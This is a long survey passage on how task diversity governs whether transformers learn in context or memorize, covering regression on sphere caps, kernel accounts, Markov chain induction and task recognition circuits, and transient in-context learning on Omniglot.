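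Related work on linear attention supports the view that the directions covered by training tasks matter. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws training tasks from several low-dimensional subspaces that share some directions. It proves that the trained model can solve any task that combines the training directions, even in regions where training tasks have zero probability. The model fails on tasks that point outside those directions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives the error when test tasks vary along different directions from training tasks. In that setting, adding training tasks can improve or worsen performance, depending on how well the two task distributions align.

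### How widely the tasks are spread

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the spread of the tasks and left their number unlimited by drawing a new task for every training sequence. They placed all task vectors on a sphere in ten dimensions and trained each transformer only on tasks from a cap, the part of the sphere within some angle $\phi$ of a fixed pole. A 90° cap covers half the sphere and a 180° cap covers all of it. The researchers trained twelve transformers, with caps from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each one on tasks from narrow bands of the sphere, all the way to the opposite pole.

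Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° solved new tasks inside the cap but did worse outside it. Those trained on caps of about 120° or more did almost equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where they had never seen a task. A second run with new initial weights and new tasks gave consistent results.

An unlimited number of training tasks is therefore not enough for a network to cover the whole task space, and neither is a set of tasks that spans all ten dimensions. Even a 15° cap contains ten vectors that span them, so the span condition from linear attention cannot explain the change at 120°.

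These networks also match neither the memorizing nor the generalizing predictor. The generalizing predictor here assumes that every task lies in the cap, so for a task outside it, the best it can do is choose the closest task inside. Networks trained on wide caps did far better than this, and even those trained on 45° caps did somewhat better. Above the transition, the networks performed much like ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about where tasks lie. Networks trained on caps narrower than about 90° beat least squares on tasks inside the cap when the context was short, because information about roughly where the task lies makes up for having few examples.

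Goddard and colleagues then varied spread and number together. They trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of every size, which produced three kinds of result:

- With too few tasks, networks failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap.
- With many tasks in a narrow cap, they solved new tasks inside it only.
- With many tasks in a wide cap, they solved new tasks everywhere.

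The boundaries ran diagonally, so the number of tasks a network needed depended on how widely the tasks were spread. A few tasks scattered over a wide cap gave poor results even inside the cap, presumably because they were too far apart. The exact boundaries depend on the error cutoff the researchers chose and on the length of training. Each network saw about 7 million sequences, compared with 128 million in the original experiment, and longer training might have moved some networks toward memorizing.

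The angle at the transition turned out to be much more stable than the threshold in task number. It stayed near 120° in every dimension tested, down to three, and in networks with two, three and ten layers. A 120° cap covers 75% of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, so the networks were not responding to the fraction of task space covered. The angle did change with the type of problem:

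| Problem | Approximate transition |
|---|---|
| Linear regression without noise | 120° |
| Linear regression with noise variance 0.25 | 135° |
| Classification (logistic regression) | 135° |
| Nonlinear regression, all parameters on one sphere | 60° |
| Nonlinear regression, each layer's parameters on its own sphere | 135° |

The difference between 120° and 135° is a single step, since the caps in the main experiment came in steps of 15°. The gap between the last two rows is harder to dismiss. In both, the task is a small neural network with 12 parameters, and only the way of sampling those parameters differs. The angle between two vectors is a natural measure of how different two linear tasks are, but nonlinear tasks may have no equally natural measure, so an angle found in one problem does not carry over to another.

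### Tasks that look like a normal distribution

Turnbull and Simon propose that the number of tasks matters mainly because it changes the statistics of the training set. They studied *kernel regression*, which fits a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. Training adjusts only the weights, so the method cannot do *feature learning*, in which a neural network builds new internal representations. It also has no attention heads or circuits.

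The kernels in their analysis fit simple polynomials before complicated ones. As the amount of data grows, a kernel learner goes through three phases:

1. It applies the average of the training tasks to every new input.
2. It learns the term $\sum_i y_i\,\mathbf{x}_i^\top\mathbf{x}$, the same combination that linear attention uses, and so estimates the task from the context. Its predictions are now close to those of ridge regression.
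3. It learns terms of higher degree, which depend on finer statistics of the training tasks and pull its predictions toward dMMSE.

Goddard and colleagues saw something like the first phase in a transformer. Early in training on a 45° cap, the network behaved as if the only part of the input that mattered was the part along the center of the cap, which is the direction of the average task.

The earlier example with training tasks $1$ and $-1$ and noise variance 0.25 shows why the second phase resembles ridge regression. If $S$ is the sum of $x_iy_i$ over the examples, the dMMSE estimate is $\tanh(4S)$, an S-shaped curve that levels off at the two stored tasks. A learner that has so far fitted only a straight line to this curve gives an estimate proportional to $S$, as ridge regression does for a given set of inputs.

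In general, suppose we keep only the mean $\hat{\boldsymbol\mu}$ and covariance $\hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}$ of the training tasks and replace the tasks themselves with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. Turnbull and Simon show that the memorizing predictor then becomes

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \left(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2\hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}^{-1}\right)^{-1}\left(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y} + \sigma^2\hat{\boldsymbol\Sigma}^{-1}\hat{\boldsymbol\mu}\right).$$

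If the mean is zero and the covariance is the identity matrix, this is exactly ridge regression. The tasks $1$ and $-1$ already have mean 0 and variance 1. They differ from a standard normal distribution only in higher moments, starting with kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails are.

A large random sample from a normal distribution looks more normal than a small one. Its covariance is closer to being the same in every direction (*isotropic*), and its higher-order statistics are closer to zero. According to Turnbull and Simon, this is largely why more tasks improve generalization. If so, a few carefully chosen tasks should work as well as many random ones.

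They tested this with a random-feature network, a two-layer network whose first layer is frozen at random values. In three dimensions, they gave it four tasks with mean zero and identity covariance, so the task vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The network solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize after nearly a billion sequences. This was a single run, and the theory predicts that the network would eventually memorize.

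They also repeated the original experiment with such networks, using 1 to 1,024 random tasks in eight dimensions. Error on new tasks followed dMMSE's up to 4 training tasks, then approached ridge regression's until about 64. Evidently, neither a transformer nor feature learning is needed for error to improve as tasks are added. However, the researchers stopped each run near the end of the second phase, and they estimated that the networks would need at least 100 times as many sequences to begin memorizing. The experiment therefore could not test for a threshold as Raventós and colleagues define it. The networks also approximated a kernel designed for this problem. Ordinary kernels learn it very slowly, so the researchers had left out unhelpful terms.

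The most direct test used three ordinary 12-layer transformers, each trained on a different set of 256 tasks in eight dimensions. All three sets had mean zero and identity covariance. The first was otherwise random. The other two were symmetric (each task appeared with its negative); one had its kurtosis reduced to 30% of the initial value, and the other had it removed. All three networks first approached ridge regression. The network trained on the random set began to memorize first, and the one trained on the reduced-kurtosis set began later. The network trained on the set without kurtosis kept generalizing for the full 300,000 steps.

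The random set also had some skewness, so the comparison between the two symmetric sets is cleaner. All the sets had the same number of tasks, so the number of tasks cannot explain the differences. The description of a regime therefore has to include how the tasks are distributed, as well as how many there are, if it is meant to predict which algorithm a network will learn.

### Is the threshold a change of circuit?

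Turnbull and Simon note that most explanations of why networks generalize and later memorize involve competing circuits. Their kernel learner has no circuits, yet it also generalizes before it memorizes, and random-feature networks do better on new tasks when they train on more tasks. Neither pattern by itself is evidence that a network has changed circuits. On Turnbull and Simon's account, the generalizing solution is an unfinished version of the memorizing one, so there may be no second mechanism.

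Someone who favors circuits can reply that a kernel and a transformer may produce similar error curves in different ways, as the sorting networks did. The same reply applies to *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024), which reports that networks built only from feedforward layers came close to ridge regression's error but failed on long contexts.

How a learner represents the problem also affects what it learns from the same tasks. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compared two simple models on *single-index* problems, in which the output is a nonlinear function of $\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{x}$ and the vector $\mathbf{a}$ is the task. Both use one layer of linear attention. The kernel learner first passes each input through a fixed nonlinear map. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs and then learns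 a nonlinear function of the result. With 24 tasks in 32 dimensions, the errors were:

| Training sequences | Learner | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 36,864 | Feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| 1,200,000 | Feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |

With enough data, the kernel learner memorized this small set of 24 tasks better than the feature learner did, but it remained much worse on new ones. Adding more tasks removed its advantage in memorizing. The ratio of tasks to dimensions may explain why. The feature learner works in the original 32 dimensions, so its ratio is 0.75 and the 24 tasks are a fairly varied training set. The fixed map turns each input into 559 numbers, which lowers the kernel learner's ratio to 0.04 and makes the same tasks a very limited training set for it.

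The kernel learner also needs much longer contexts, with on the order of $d^k$ examples to recover a component of degree $k$, while the feature learner recovers all components at once from a number proportional to $d$. Gu and colleagues' results support the view that feature learning matters in practice, and Turnbull and Simon agree that it makes in-context learning more efficient. However, neither of these one-layer models is a full transformer, and a learned nonlinear function at the output is very different from a circuit.

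Defenders of circuits can make a better argument from the original regression experiment. If generalizing is only unfinished memorizing, enough data should push a network toward dMMSE for any finite number of tasks, yet above the threshold, more data pushed networks away from it. Turnbull and Simon can answer that those networks were still in the second phase, which fits the slow drift that Wurgaft and colleagues measured. But a gradual progression through the same phases does not obviously predict the break in the law for the early stopping time.

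The kurtosis experiment is the best evidence for Turnbull and Simon's account because it used real transformers and changed the proposed cause directly. But it measured only outputs, so it can't rule out a separate memorizing circuit. Training might use the finer statistics of the tasks to build such a circuit, and removing those statistics would then delay the circuit's formation. Telling the two accounts apart would require looking inside the networks for components whose removal stops memorizing but leaves generalizing intact. Researchers have traced circuits on each side of a threshold in networks trained on Markov chains, but Turnbull and Simon did not attempt this for regression.

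## Markov chains: four algorithms and two thresholds

The regression experiments compared networks' outputs but did not identify their circuits. Transformers trained on Markov chains also switch from memorizing to generalizing as the number of tasks grows, and researchers have traced circuits in both the memorizing and the generalizing networks. They have also found evidence of two thresholds with different causes.

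### The task

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A chain with ten states can be described by a 10-by-10 table of transition probabilities, where each row gives the chances of moving from one state to each of the ten. In the long run, the chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state, and these shares are its *stationary distribution*.

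Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, used such chains as tasks. They drew between 4 and 2,048 tables at random and kept them fixed. For each training sequence, they picked one table and generated 512 states from it. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict each state from the ones before it, without a label identifying the chain. As in the regression experiments, every batch contained new sequences.

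In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) repeated this design with sequences of 256 states and a vector of 64 numbers at each position. Their task diversity, $K$, is the number of training chains.

### Four ways to predict the next state

An algorithm for this task can rely on stored chains or on the context alone. It can use the context to measure either how often each state occurs or how often each state follows another. Park and colleagues were the first to map where the four combinations appear. Gibson and colleagues call them 1-Gen, 2-Gen, 1-Mem and 2-Mem, with 1 for algorithms that look at single states and 2 for those that look at pairs.

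The generalizing algorithms only count. After $n$ states, the last of which is $\mu$, they give the next state $\tau$ the probability

$$\text{1-Gen: } \frac{n_\tau + 1}{n + 10}, \qquad \text{2-Gen: } \frac{m_{\tau\mu} + 1}{n_\mu + 10}.$$

Here $n_\tau$ is the number of times $\tau$ has occurred, $m_{\tau\mu}$ is the number of times it has followed $\mu$, and $n_\mu$ is the number of transitions out of $\mu$ so far. The memorizing algorithms average the stored tables instead:

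$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu},$$

where $T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}$ is the probability that chain $k$ moves from $\mu$ to $\tau$. The weight $p_k$ measures how well chain $k$ fits the context. 1-Mem judges the fit by comparing the states in the context with the chain's stationary distribution, and 2-Mem judges it by the transitions.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains. One chain switches state 90% of the time, and the other stays in the same state 90% of the time. The context is A B A B A B A B A.

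| Algorithm | Evidence from the context | Uses stored chains | Chance that B comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | single states | no | 45% |
| 2-Gen | pairs | no | 83% |
| 1-Mem | single states | yes | 50% |
| 2-Mem | pairs | yes | 90% |

1-Mem cannot distinguish the two chains, because both spend half their time in each state. 2-Mem identifies the switching chain almost at once. If the context came from a new chain that always switches, 2-Gen's predicted probability of a switch would approach the correct value of 100% as the context grew, while 2-Mem's would stay at 90%.

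For this task, 2-Mem is the memorizing predictor and 2-Gen is the generalizing one. As the context grows, 2-Mem narrows its choice down to one stored chain. With ten states, this can make its predictions on a new chain worse than if it had kept averaging over all the stored chains. Park and colleagues found that a random transition table is usually further from the nearest stored table than from the average of all the stored tables.

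Park and colleagues used two tests to identify which algorithm a network was using. They first shuffled the context, which preserves the state counts but destroys the pair counts, so it worsens predictions only in networks that use pair counts. They then gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training tables than to the same number of new random tables, as they should be if the network relies on stored chains. Together, the tests divided the networks into four regions, one for each algorithm.

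Many networks near the borders behaved like mixtures of the four algorithms. Park and colleagues fitted each network's predictions with a weighted average of the four, and the fit was almost perfect at every setting. They fitted the weights only on sequences from training chains, yet the same weights predicted how the error on new chains rose and fell during training. This is decent evidence that the four algorithms describe at least the networks' outputs well.

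### Training with few, some and many chains

Gibson and colleagues trained networks on 8 to 1,024 chains for a million steps each and compared them with all four algorithms throughout. Nearly all of the networks began by approximating 1-Gen. What they did next depended on $K$:

- With few chains, a network moved on to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. It never learned to predict new chains well.
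- With many chains, it stayed at 1-Gen for a while and then changed abruptly to 2-Gen. Its loss on training chains and new chains dropped together.
- With an intermediate number, it made the same abrupt change to 2-Gen but later drifted to 2-Mem. Its training loss kept falling while its predictions on new chains got worse.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) had already described the path that training takes with many chains in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They drew the chain for each training example from a broad distribution over chains. Their networks started with uniform predictions, moved to single-state counts and then switched abruptly to pair counts. They also found signs that the single-state solution delays the better pair-count solution.

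In Park and colleagues' experiments, the error on new chains after 839 training steps dropped sharply when the number of training chains reached about 64. Generalization was transient with between roughly 32 and 1,024 training chains.

Aswadi and colleagues retrained networks on this task and estimated their implicit posteriors. They again found a diversity threshold and transient generalization, but the transient case had only 8 chains. Differences in training may explain the lower number. Their comparison may also matter, because they measured the distance to two reference posteriors, both based on pairs of states. A network in an early single-state phase matches neither but could still be closer to the generalizing one.

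### The statistical induction head

The networks that implement 2-Gen contain what Edelman and colleagues named a statistical induction head. Instead of copying what followed one earlier occurrence of the current state, it averages over all of them and so produces frequencies:

1. At every position, the first attention layer looks at the previous state. Each position then holds a pair, the state there and the one before it.
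2. At the current position, the second attention layer looks for positions whose "previous" entry matches the current state. These are the positions just after earlier occurrences of that state.
3. It averages the states it finds there. If the current state is C, and C has been followed by A three times and by D once, the average is three parts A to one part D.
4. The last part of the network turns this average into probabilities.

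In theory, the circuit needs only the two attention layers. In the networks Gibson and colleagues traced, most of the information also passed through the first MLP, which they think may clean up the pairs before the matching step.

### The task recognition head

2-Mem runs on a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call the task recognition head. It begins in the same way, with the first attention layer looking at the previous state:

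1. *Encode.* The first MLP turns each pair of neighboring states into a vector, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
2. *Pool.* The second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages these vectors. The result is the *task vector*,
$$\varphi_n = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \cdots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}.$$
3. *Decode.* The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the stored transition probabilities for that state in that chain.

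The encoding has to be nonlinear. If the vector for a pair were a vector for the first state plus a vector for the second, the sequences ABABAB and AAABBB would have nearly the same average, because they contain the same number of each letter. The task vector would then carry no information about order. Attention can only take weighted sums of the state vectors, so the circuit needs the first MLP.

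Both circuits attend to the previous state in the first layer, so this pattern shows only that a network uses pairs. The circuits differ in the second layer, where 2-Gen networks concentrate attention on positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current state, while 2-Mem networks spread it out.

### The evidence for the circuits

Park and colleagues had seen these attention patterns in a network trained on 64 chains. Its second layer attended broadly at step 189, matched states like an induction head at step 855, and attended broadly again by step 110,133, when the network had returned to memorizing. They also looked for stored chains in the last MLP. For each neuron, they worked out which next states it favored, then searched for the neurons that best matched the rows of a transition table. With 4 training chains, the average mismatch was 0.09 for training chains and 0.17 for unseen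 ones. With 2,048 chains the figures were 0.17 and 0.18, so the neurons hardly favored the training chains at all. (The mismatch is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.)

None of this showed that the components caused the predictions, as Park and colleagues acknowledged. To test for causation, Gibson and colleagues ablated 23 connections between parts of the network one at a time, replacing the vector that each connection carries with its average over a batch of sequences. If the predictions changed a lot, they added the connection to a draft circuit. They then ablated every connection outside the draft at once and checked how well the remaining network reproduced the original predictions. Finally, they added or removed single connections to see whether that improved the draft.

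For each of the four algorithms, a small set of connections retained much of the performance, and removing any of them made the predictions worse. The generalizing circuits came from networks trained on 1,024 chains and the memorizing ones from networks trained on 32. In memorizing networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the same small circuit did not perform well, and adding single connections helped only a little. The small circuit therefore describes 2-Mem best at low data diversity.

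A patching experiment tested the task vector more directly. Gibson and colleagues ran a network on a sequence from chain A and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then ran it on a sequence from chain B, replacing that layer's output with the saved one. The network predicted the next state from the current state of the chain B sequence, but used chain A's transition probabilities. Patching from B into A had the corresponding effect. The method also worked for the networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, so the task vector is still central there, even if the rest of the circuit is more complicated.

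The network evidently uses the task vector to distinguish among the chains it has stored. If the vector held only the pair counts, swapping it could still change the predictions without any stored chain being involved. To test this possibility, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read either the pair statistics or the chain's identity from the task vector, and compared the results with those for vectors optimized to hold one or the other. As long as $K$ was not too large for the network's width, the task vectors carried more information about chain identity than the vectors optimized for pair statistics did. They never carried more information about pair statistics than the vectors optimized for chain identity.

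### Why the induction head forms suddenly

Above the first threshold, the induction head took about the same number of steps to form regardless of the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues explain the timing with a much simpler transformer in which only two attention parameters matter: $\delta$, which sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and $\beta$, which sets how strongly the second layer matches states.

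An induction head needs both. A rough calculation suggests that raising either one alone brings no benefit, so training should get stuck near zero. A more careful calculation finds two small regularities in the data that push both parameters up:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}.$$

Here $t$ is training time, $N$ is the sequence length, $H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{N}$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are constants that depend on the distribution of chains. $F_1$ comes from a slight tendency of random chains to return to the state they were in two steps earlier. The sum of the probabilities of such a return over all ten states exceeds 1 by about 0.08. $I$ comes from a weak correlation between the current state and the states that tend to follow it.

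Both parameters then grow slowly while the loss barely changes. Once they are large enough for the two layers to work together, the loss falls steeply and the induction head forms. The two regularities hold for random chains in general, which fits the finding that the timing does not depend on $K$.

Gibson and colleagues tested the theory by resampling the second-to-last state in each sequence, which removes the tendency to return. As the theory predicts, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory also predicts how the waiting time depends on sequence length. That prediction held in a less simplified transformer trained with plain gradient descent but failed with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order that the main experiments also used. The theory explains well why the change can be sudden, but it does not give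 the exact timing in a standard transformer.

### The first threshold: a race between circuits

The first threshold, $K_1^*$, is the number of chains above which a network forms an induction head at some point in training. Gibson and colleagues put it at about 94. Near this value, networks with different seeds fell into two groups, with few in between. Of the 64 seeds trained at $K = 94$, some formed the induction head early, and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps. As in the sorting experiment, networks trained with the same data setting learned one of two algorithms, depending on the seed.

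Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to a race between the induction head and the 1-Mem circuit. They describe the network's prediction as a mixture,

$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b,$$

where $\hat{\pi}_a$ and $\hat{\pi}_b$ are the predictions of the two circuits and $\vartheta$ is the weight on the first. Training raises the weight of whichever circuit currently predicts better. It also improves each circuit in proportion to its weight, so a circuit that falls behind improves more slowly and falls further behind. The circuit that gets ahead early can win even if the other would have been better in the end. More chains make memorizing slower and leave the timing of the induction head unchanged, so above some number of chains the induction head gets there first. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition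 from memorization to generalization*, had earlier proposed a theory based on learning speeds, while Wurgaft and colleagues explain such transitions by a trade-off between loss and complexity.

If speed is what matters, changing the speed of one circuit should move the threshold. Gibson and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- They slowed the induction head by cutting the learning rate of the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth. The threshold roughly doubled.
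- They sped up memorizing by giving the second MLP a vector that identified the true chain. The threshold rose about tenfold.

In both cases they checked that the other circuit learned at its usual speed.

Slowing the induction head is the better test of the race explanation because the lower learning rate moved the threshold without changing either algorithm's loss or what the network can compute. The threshold should not have moved if the network simply ended up with whichever algorithm had the lower loss. That alternative is otherwise plausible, since 1-Mem gets worse as chains are added (single-state counts no longer suffice to identify the right one), and above some $K$ its loss is higher than that of 2-Gen. Supplying the chain's identity is harder to interpret because it makes memorizing more accurate as well as faster.

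### The second threshold: a limit on storage

After the induction head forms, a network that can store the training chains can still reduce its loss on them by switching from 2-Gen to 2-Mem. Between the two thresholds, networks generalize first and memorize later. Above the second threshold, $K_2^*$, Gibson and colleagues expect a network to keep generalizing however long it trains.

They could not observe this threshold directly. The loss continues to fall slowly in networks trained on many chains, and one that has not memorized yet might do so later. Instead, they measured the time between the appearance of 2-Gen and the point where the training loss fell below what 2-Gen can achieve, which is impossible without some memorizing. This time grew rapidly with the number of chains and roughly followed

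$$\Delta\tau_K \propto (K_2^* - K)^{-2}.$$

The formula goes to infinity at $K = K_2^*$, and the best fit puts that point at about 7,000 chains.

They also counted how many chains a network had memorized, meaning those it predicted better than 2-Gen does. Beyond about 256 chains, networks memorized a steadily shrinking share of them. Extrapolating that decline to zero puts the threshold at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but both are extrapolations from four seeds, and a modest bend in either curve would move the threshold a long way. The window's endpoint is therefore much less certain than its existence.

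To find out what limits storage, Gibson and colleagues built a stripped-down network that contains only the task recognition head. It receives the pairs directly, averages their encodings and decodes the result. They varied the size of each part and measured the limit, the number of chains at which memorizing stopped beating 2-Gen. Adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut the limit about tenfold, and lengthening the task vector raised it steeply. Recognizing a chain is apparently easy, but storing thousands of tables and retrieving the right one is hard. The full transformer's decoder has only one hidden layer, so these results identify the likely bottleneck but do not predict the figure of 7,000.

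The two thresholds could also help explain why, in linear regression, the base model began to depart from dMMSE at about 64 tasks but had a threshold above 16,000. That threshold marks where more data stops favoring memorizing, so it resembles $K_2^*$, while the earlier departure looks more like $K_1^*$. If this parallel holds, the regression threshold should rise with a network's capacity, but the evidence on that was mixed. Confirming the parallel would require tracing the circuits for regression too.

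### The same predictions from a different circuit

The task recognition head can also generalize, although so far it has been the circuit that memorizes while the induction head generalizes. Gibson and colleagues trained their stripped-down network, which cannot form an induction head, on more and more chains. With enough chains and a long enough task vector, its loss on both training chains and new ones approached that of 2-Gen.

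The task vector needs about 100 numbers, one for each entry in a ten-state transition table. A vector of that size can hold the pair statistics of the whole context, and the decoder can read the row for the current state from it. But when the same network was trained on few chains, it used the vector to tell them apart and generalized poorly. The training data therefore determine what the circuit does, within the limits of its size.

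The same thing happened when Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer of a full transformer to attend evenly to all positions, which prevents an induction head from forming. All four phases appeared as usual once the model's vectors had about 100 numbers.

Two networks can therefore both implement 2-Gen, one by matching states in the context and the other by summarizing the context in a single vector. Comparing their outputs with the four algorithms would not distinguish them. In the standard transformers, which had only 64 numbers per position, the induction head appeared together with generalization. The restricted networks show that a network can also generalize by summarizing the context, but it remains unknown how often a wider transformer that could use either method would learn to summarize.

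### How the thresholds depend on the setup

The four phases still appeared after most of the changes that Gibson and colleagues made to the network and the data. The exception was a one-layer network, which never reached either of the pair-based phases. The circuits for both of those phases need one attention layer to form pairs and another to use them.

The boundaries between phases are much less stable. When Park and colleagues made the network four times as wide, 2-Gen appeared only with at least 1,024 chains, 16 times the earlier threshold. With two states instead of ten, even 2,048 chains were almost never enough to produce 2-Gen, since a two-state table is easy to store. When each token also recorded the latest transition, the 1-Mem phase disappeared, because pairs were then as easy to count as single states. A network with learned position vectors instead of rotary encoding, trained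 on 128 chains, showed 1-Mem first and 2-Gen much later.

The effect of width also depends on what the experimenter holds constant. Park and colleagues gave all networks the same amount of computation, so the wider ones trained for fewer steps, and generalizing became harder as width increased. When they gave all networks the same number of steps, larger networks seemed to generalize more readily. This may be why *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (Lepage, Mary and Picard, 2025) reports both a minimum network size and a minimum training-set size for generalizing. Such results are comparable only if the description of the regime includes the training budget.

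In all these experiments, the next state depends only on the current one, so using longer patterns can't improve an algorithm's predictions. Words in a text depend on much more than the previous word. Gibson and colleagues expect that data with longer dependencies would produce further transitions in deeper networks, one for each length of pattern. The experiments with two layers and ten states show that task diversity can change the circuit, but they give little evidence of how many circuits compete in a larger network or where its thresholds lie.

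## Labeled images: why in-context learning appears and then fades

In the Markov chain experiments, networks trained on an intermediate number of chains generalized first and memorized later. Singh and colleagues had already described the same kind of shift in image classification. Later experiments on a small version of the task traced the shift to a single layer and found training data that prevent it.

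### The task

Chan and colleagues built the task from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. Every character is a class with its own numeric label, which stays the same throughout training. The network sees eight labeled images and has to predict the label of a ninth, the query.

In a *bursty* sequence, three of the eight context images show the query's character. Another three show a second character, so the network can't just pick the most frequent label. It can either find the matching images and copy their label, or recall the label that always goes with the query's character. In a non-bursty sequence, the context images are chosen at random and rarely include the query's character, so the network usually has to recall the label.

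The in-context test shows two unfamiliar characters four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Both labels belonged to other characters during training, so the network has to override what it learned about those labels. Chan and colleagues scored only the choice between 0 and 1, so chance accuracy is 50%. On the in-weights test, where the query's character does not appear in the context, chance accuracy is about 1 in 1,600.

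### Data that favor in-context learning

Chan and colleagues trained twelve-layer transformers, with a vector of 64 numbers at each position, for 500,000 steps. A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning, because only non-bursty sequences require a network to store labels.

With 90% of sequences bursty, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. The trend continued when the researchers added rotated and mirrored images as new characters, for a total of 12,800. Even after the same number of exposures per character, a network trained on 1,600 characters had memorized far less than one trained on fewer, so the weaker in-weights learning was not simply a result of seeing each character less often.

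Giving each character several possible labels had a similar effect. A character's label stayed the same within a sequence but could change between sequences, which made the context more reliable than memory.

In-context learning grew stronger with more variation within a class, which surprised the researchers. It was weakest when every character had only one image, and stronger when they added noise to that image or used all 20 drawings. Varied drawings make it harder to match the query to the context, but they evidently hurt memorization more.

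Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, tested the role of difficulty more directly. With 200, 400 or 600 characters, their bursty sequences produced no in-context learning. They then gave the query's character a wrong label in 20% of sequences, and used the same wrong label wherever that character appeared in the context. Copying the label from the context still worked in these sequences, but recalling it from memory did not. In-context learning now appeared, even with 200 characters.

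In all of these experiments, networks that were good at one kind of learning were poor at the other. Chan and colleagues got both in a single network by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipfian distribution, in which the character of rank $x$ appears with probability

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}.$$

When the exponent $\alpha$ is 0, all characters are equally common. With 12,800 characters, the ten most common ones make up about 29% of the images at $\alpha = 1$ and about 94% at $\alpha = 2$. Networks trained with $\alpha = 0$ learned only in context. As the exponent rose, in-context learning declined and the networks memorized the ten most common characters. At $\alpha = 1$, they did well on both tests. They did not memorize the rare characters at any exponent.

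Word frequencies in many languages also follow an exponent of about 1, which might help explain in-context learning in language models, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best exponent may depend on the training setup. The result also depends on the scoring. When the researchers counted all possible labels instead of only 0 and 1, networks trained with $\alpha = 1$ did relatively worse on the in-context test because they often gave a label that was not in the context, even though they were able to use the context.

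The right data did not produce in-context learning without the right architecture. Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and have no attention. None of the 60 runs, which used various learning rates, did better than chance on the in-context test.

### The rise and fall

When many sequences were non-bursty, Chan and colleagues sometimes saw in-context learning decline before training ended. This made sense because a network can solve non-bursty sequences only by storing labels. With mostly bursty data, in-context learning seemed to last.

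Singh and colleagues made every sequence bursty and trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as the earlier experiments. They kept the twelve layers and used 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each. In-context learning could now solve the whole training task, so the network didn't need to store any labels. Accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked some time after the point where the earlier experiments had stopped, and then fell. Training loss fell throughout.

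The network was not memorizing whole sequences. The longest runs used about 1.6 billion of the more than $10^{27}$ possible sequences, so only the characters and their labels repeated.

The researchers then varied the data and the network:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More or fewer layers | No clear trend in the peak, similar decline |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
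| More drawings per character (10, 15, 20) | Higher peak, faster decline |
| Zipf exponent 1 instead of 0 | Much later peak, slow decline |
| Zipf exponent 2 | Never appears |
| Longer vectors | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Moderate L2 regularization | No decline during the run |

Adding characters and adding drawings of each character both enlarge the dataset, but they affect in-context learning differently. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. In-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with more characters. It was worse with 160 drawings per character than with 20, so variation within a class helps only up to a point.

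The earlier networks trained at a Zipf exponent of $\alpha = 1$ had both abilities after 500,000 steps, but in the longer runs in-context learning eventually declined at that exponent too. Singh and colleagues concluded that their only effective way to keep both abilities in one network was to stop training at the right time. They suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural language may delay the decline in language models, which would explain why nobody had reported it there.

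The researchers ran each setting with two random seeds, and both runs behaved alike. Two seeds are enough to trust the rise and fall of in-context learning, which recurred in almost every setting, but too few to rank settings with similar peaks. The seed mattered more when the researchers replaced the images with token vectors from the language model LLaMA, grouped into clusters of similar tokens. With one seed, in-context learning never appeared. Wherever it did appear, it later declined, usually sooner than with images.

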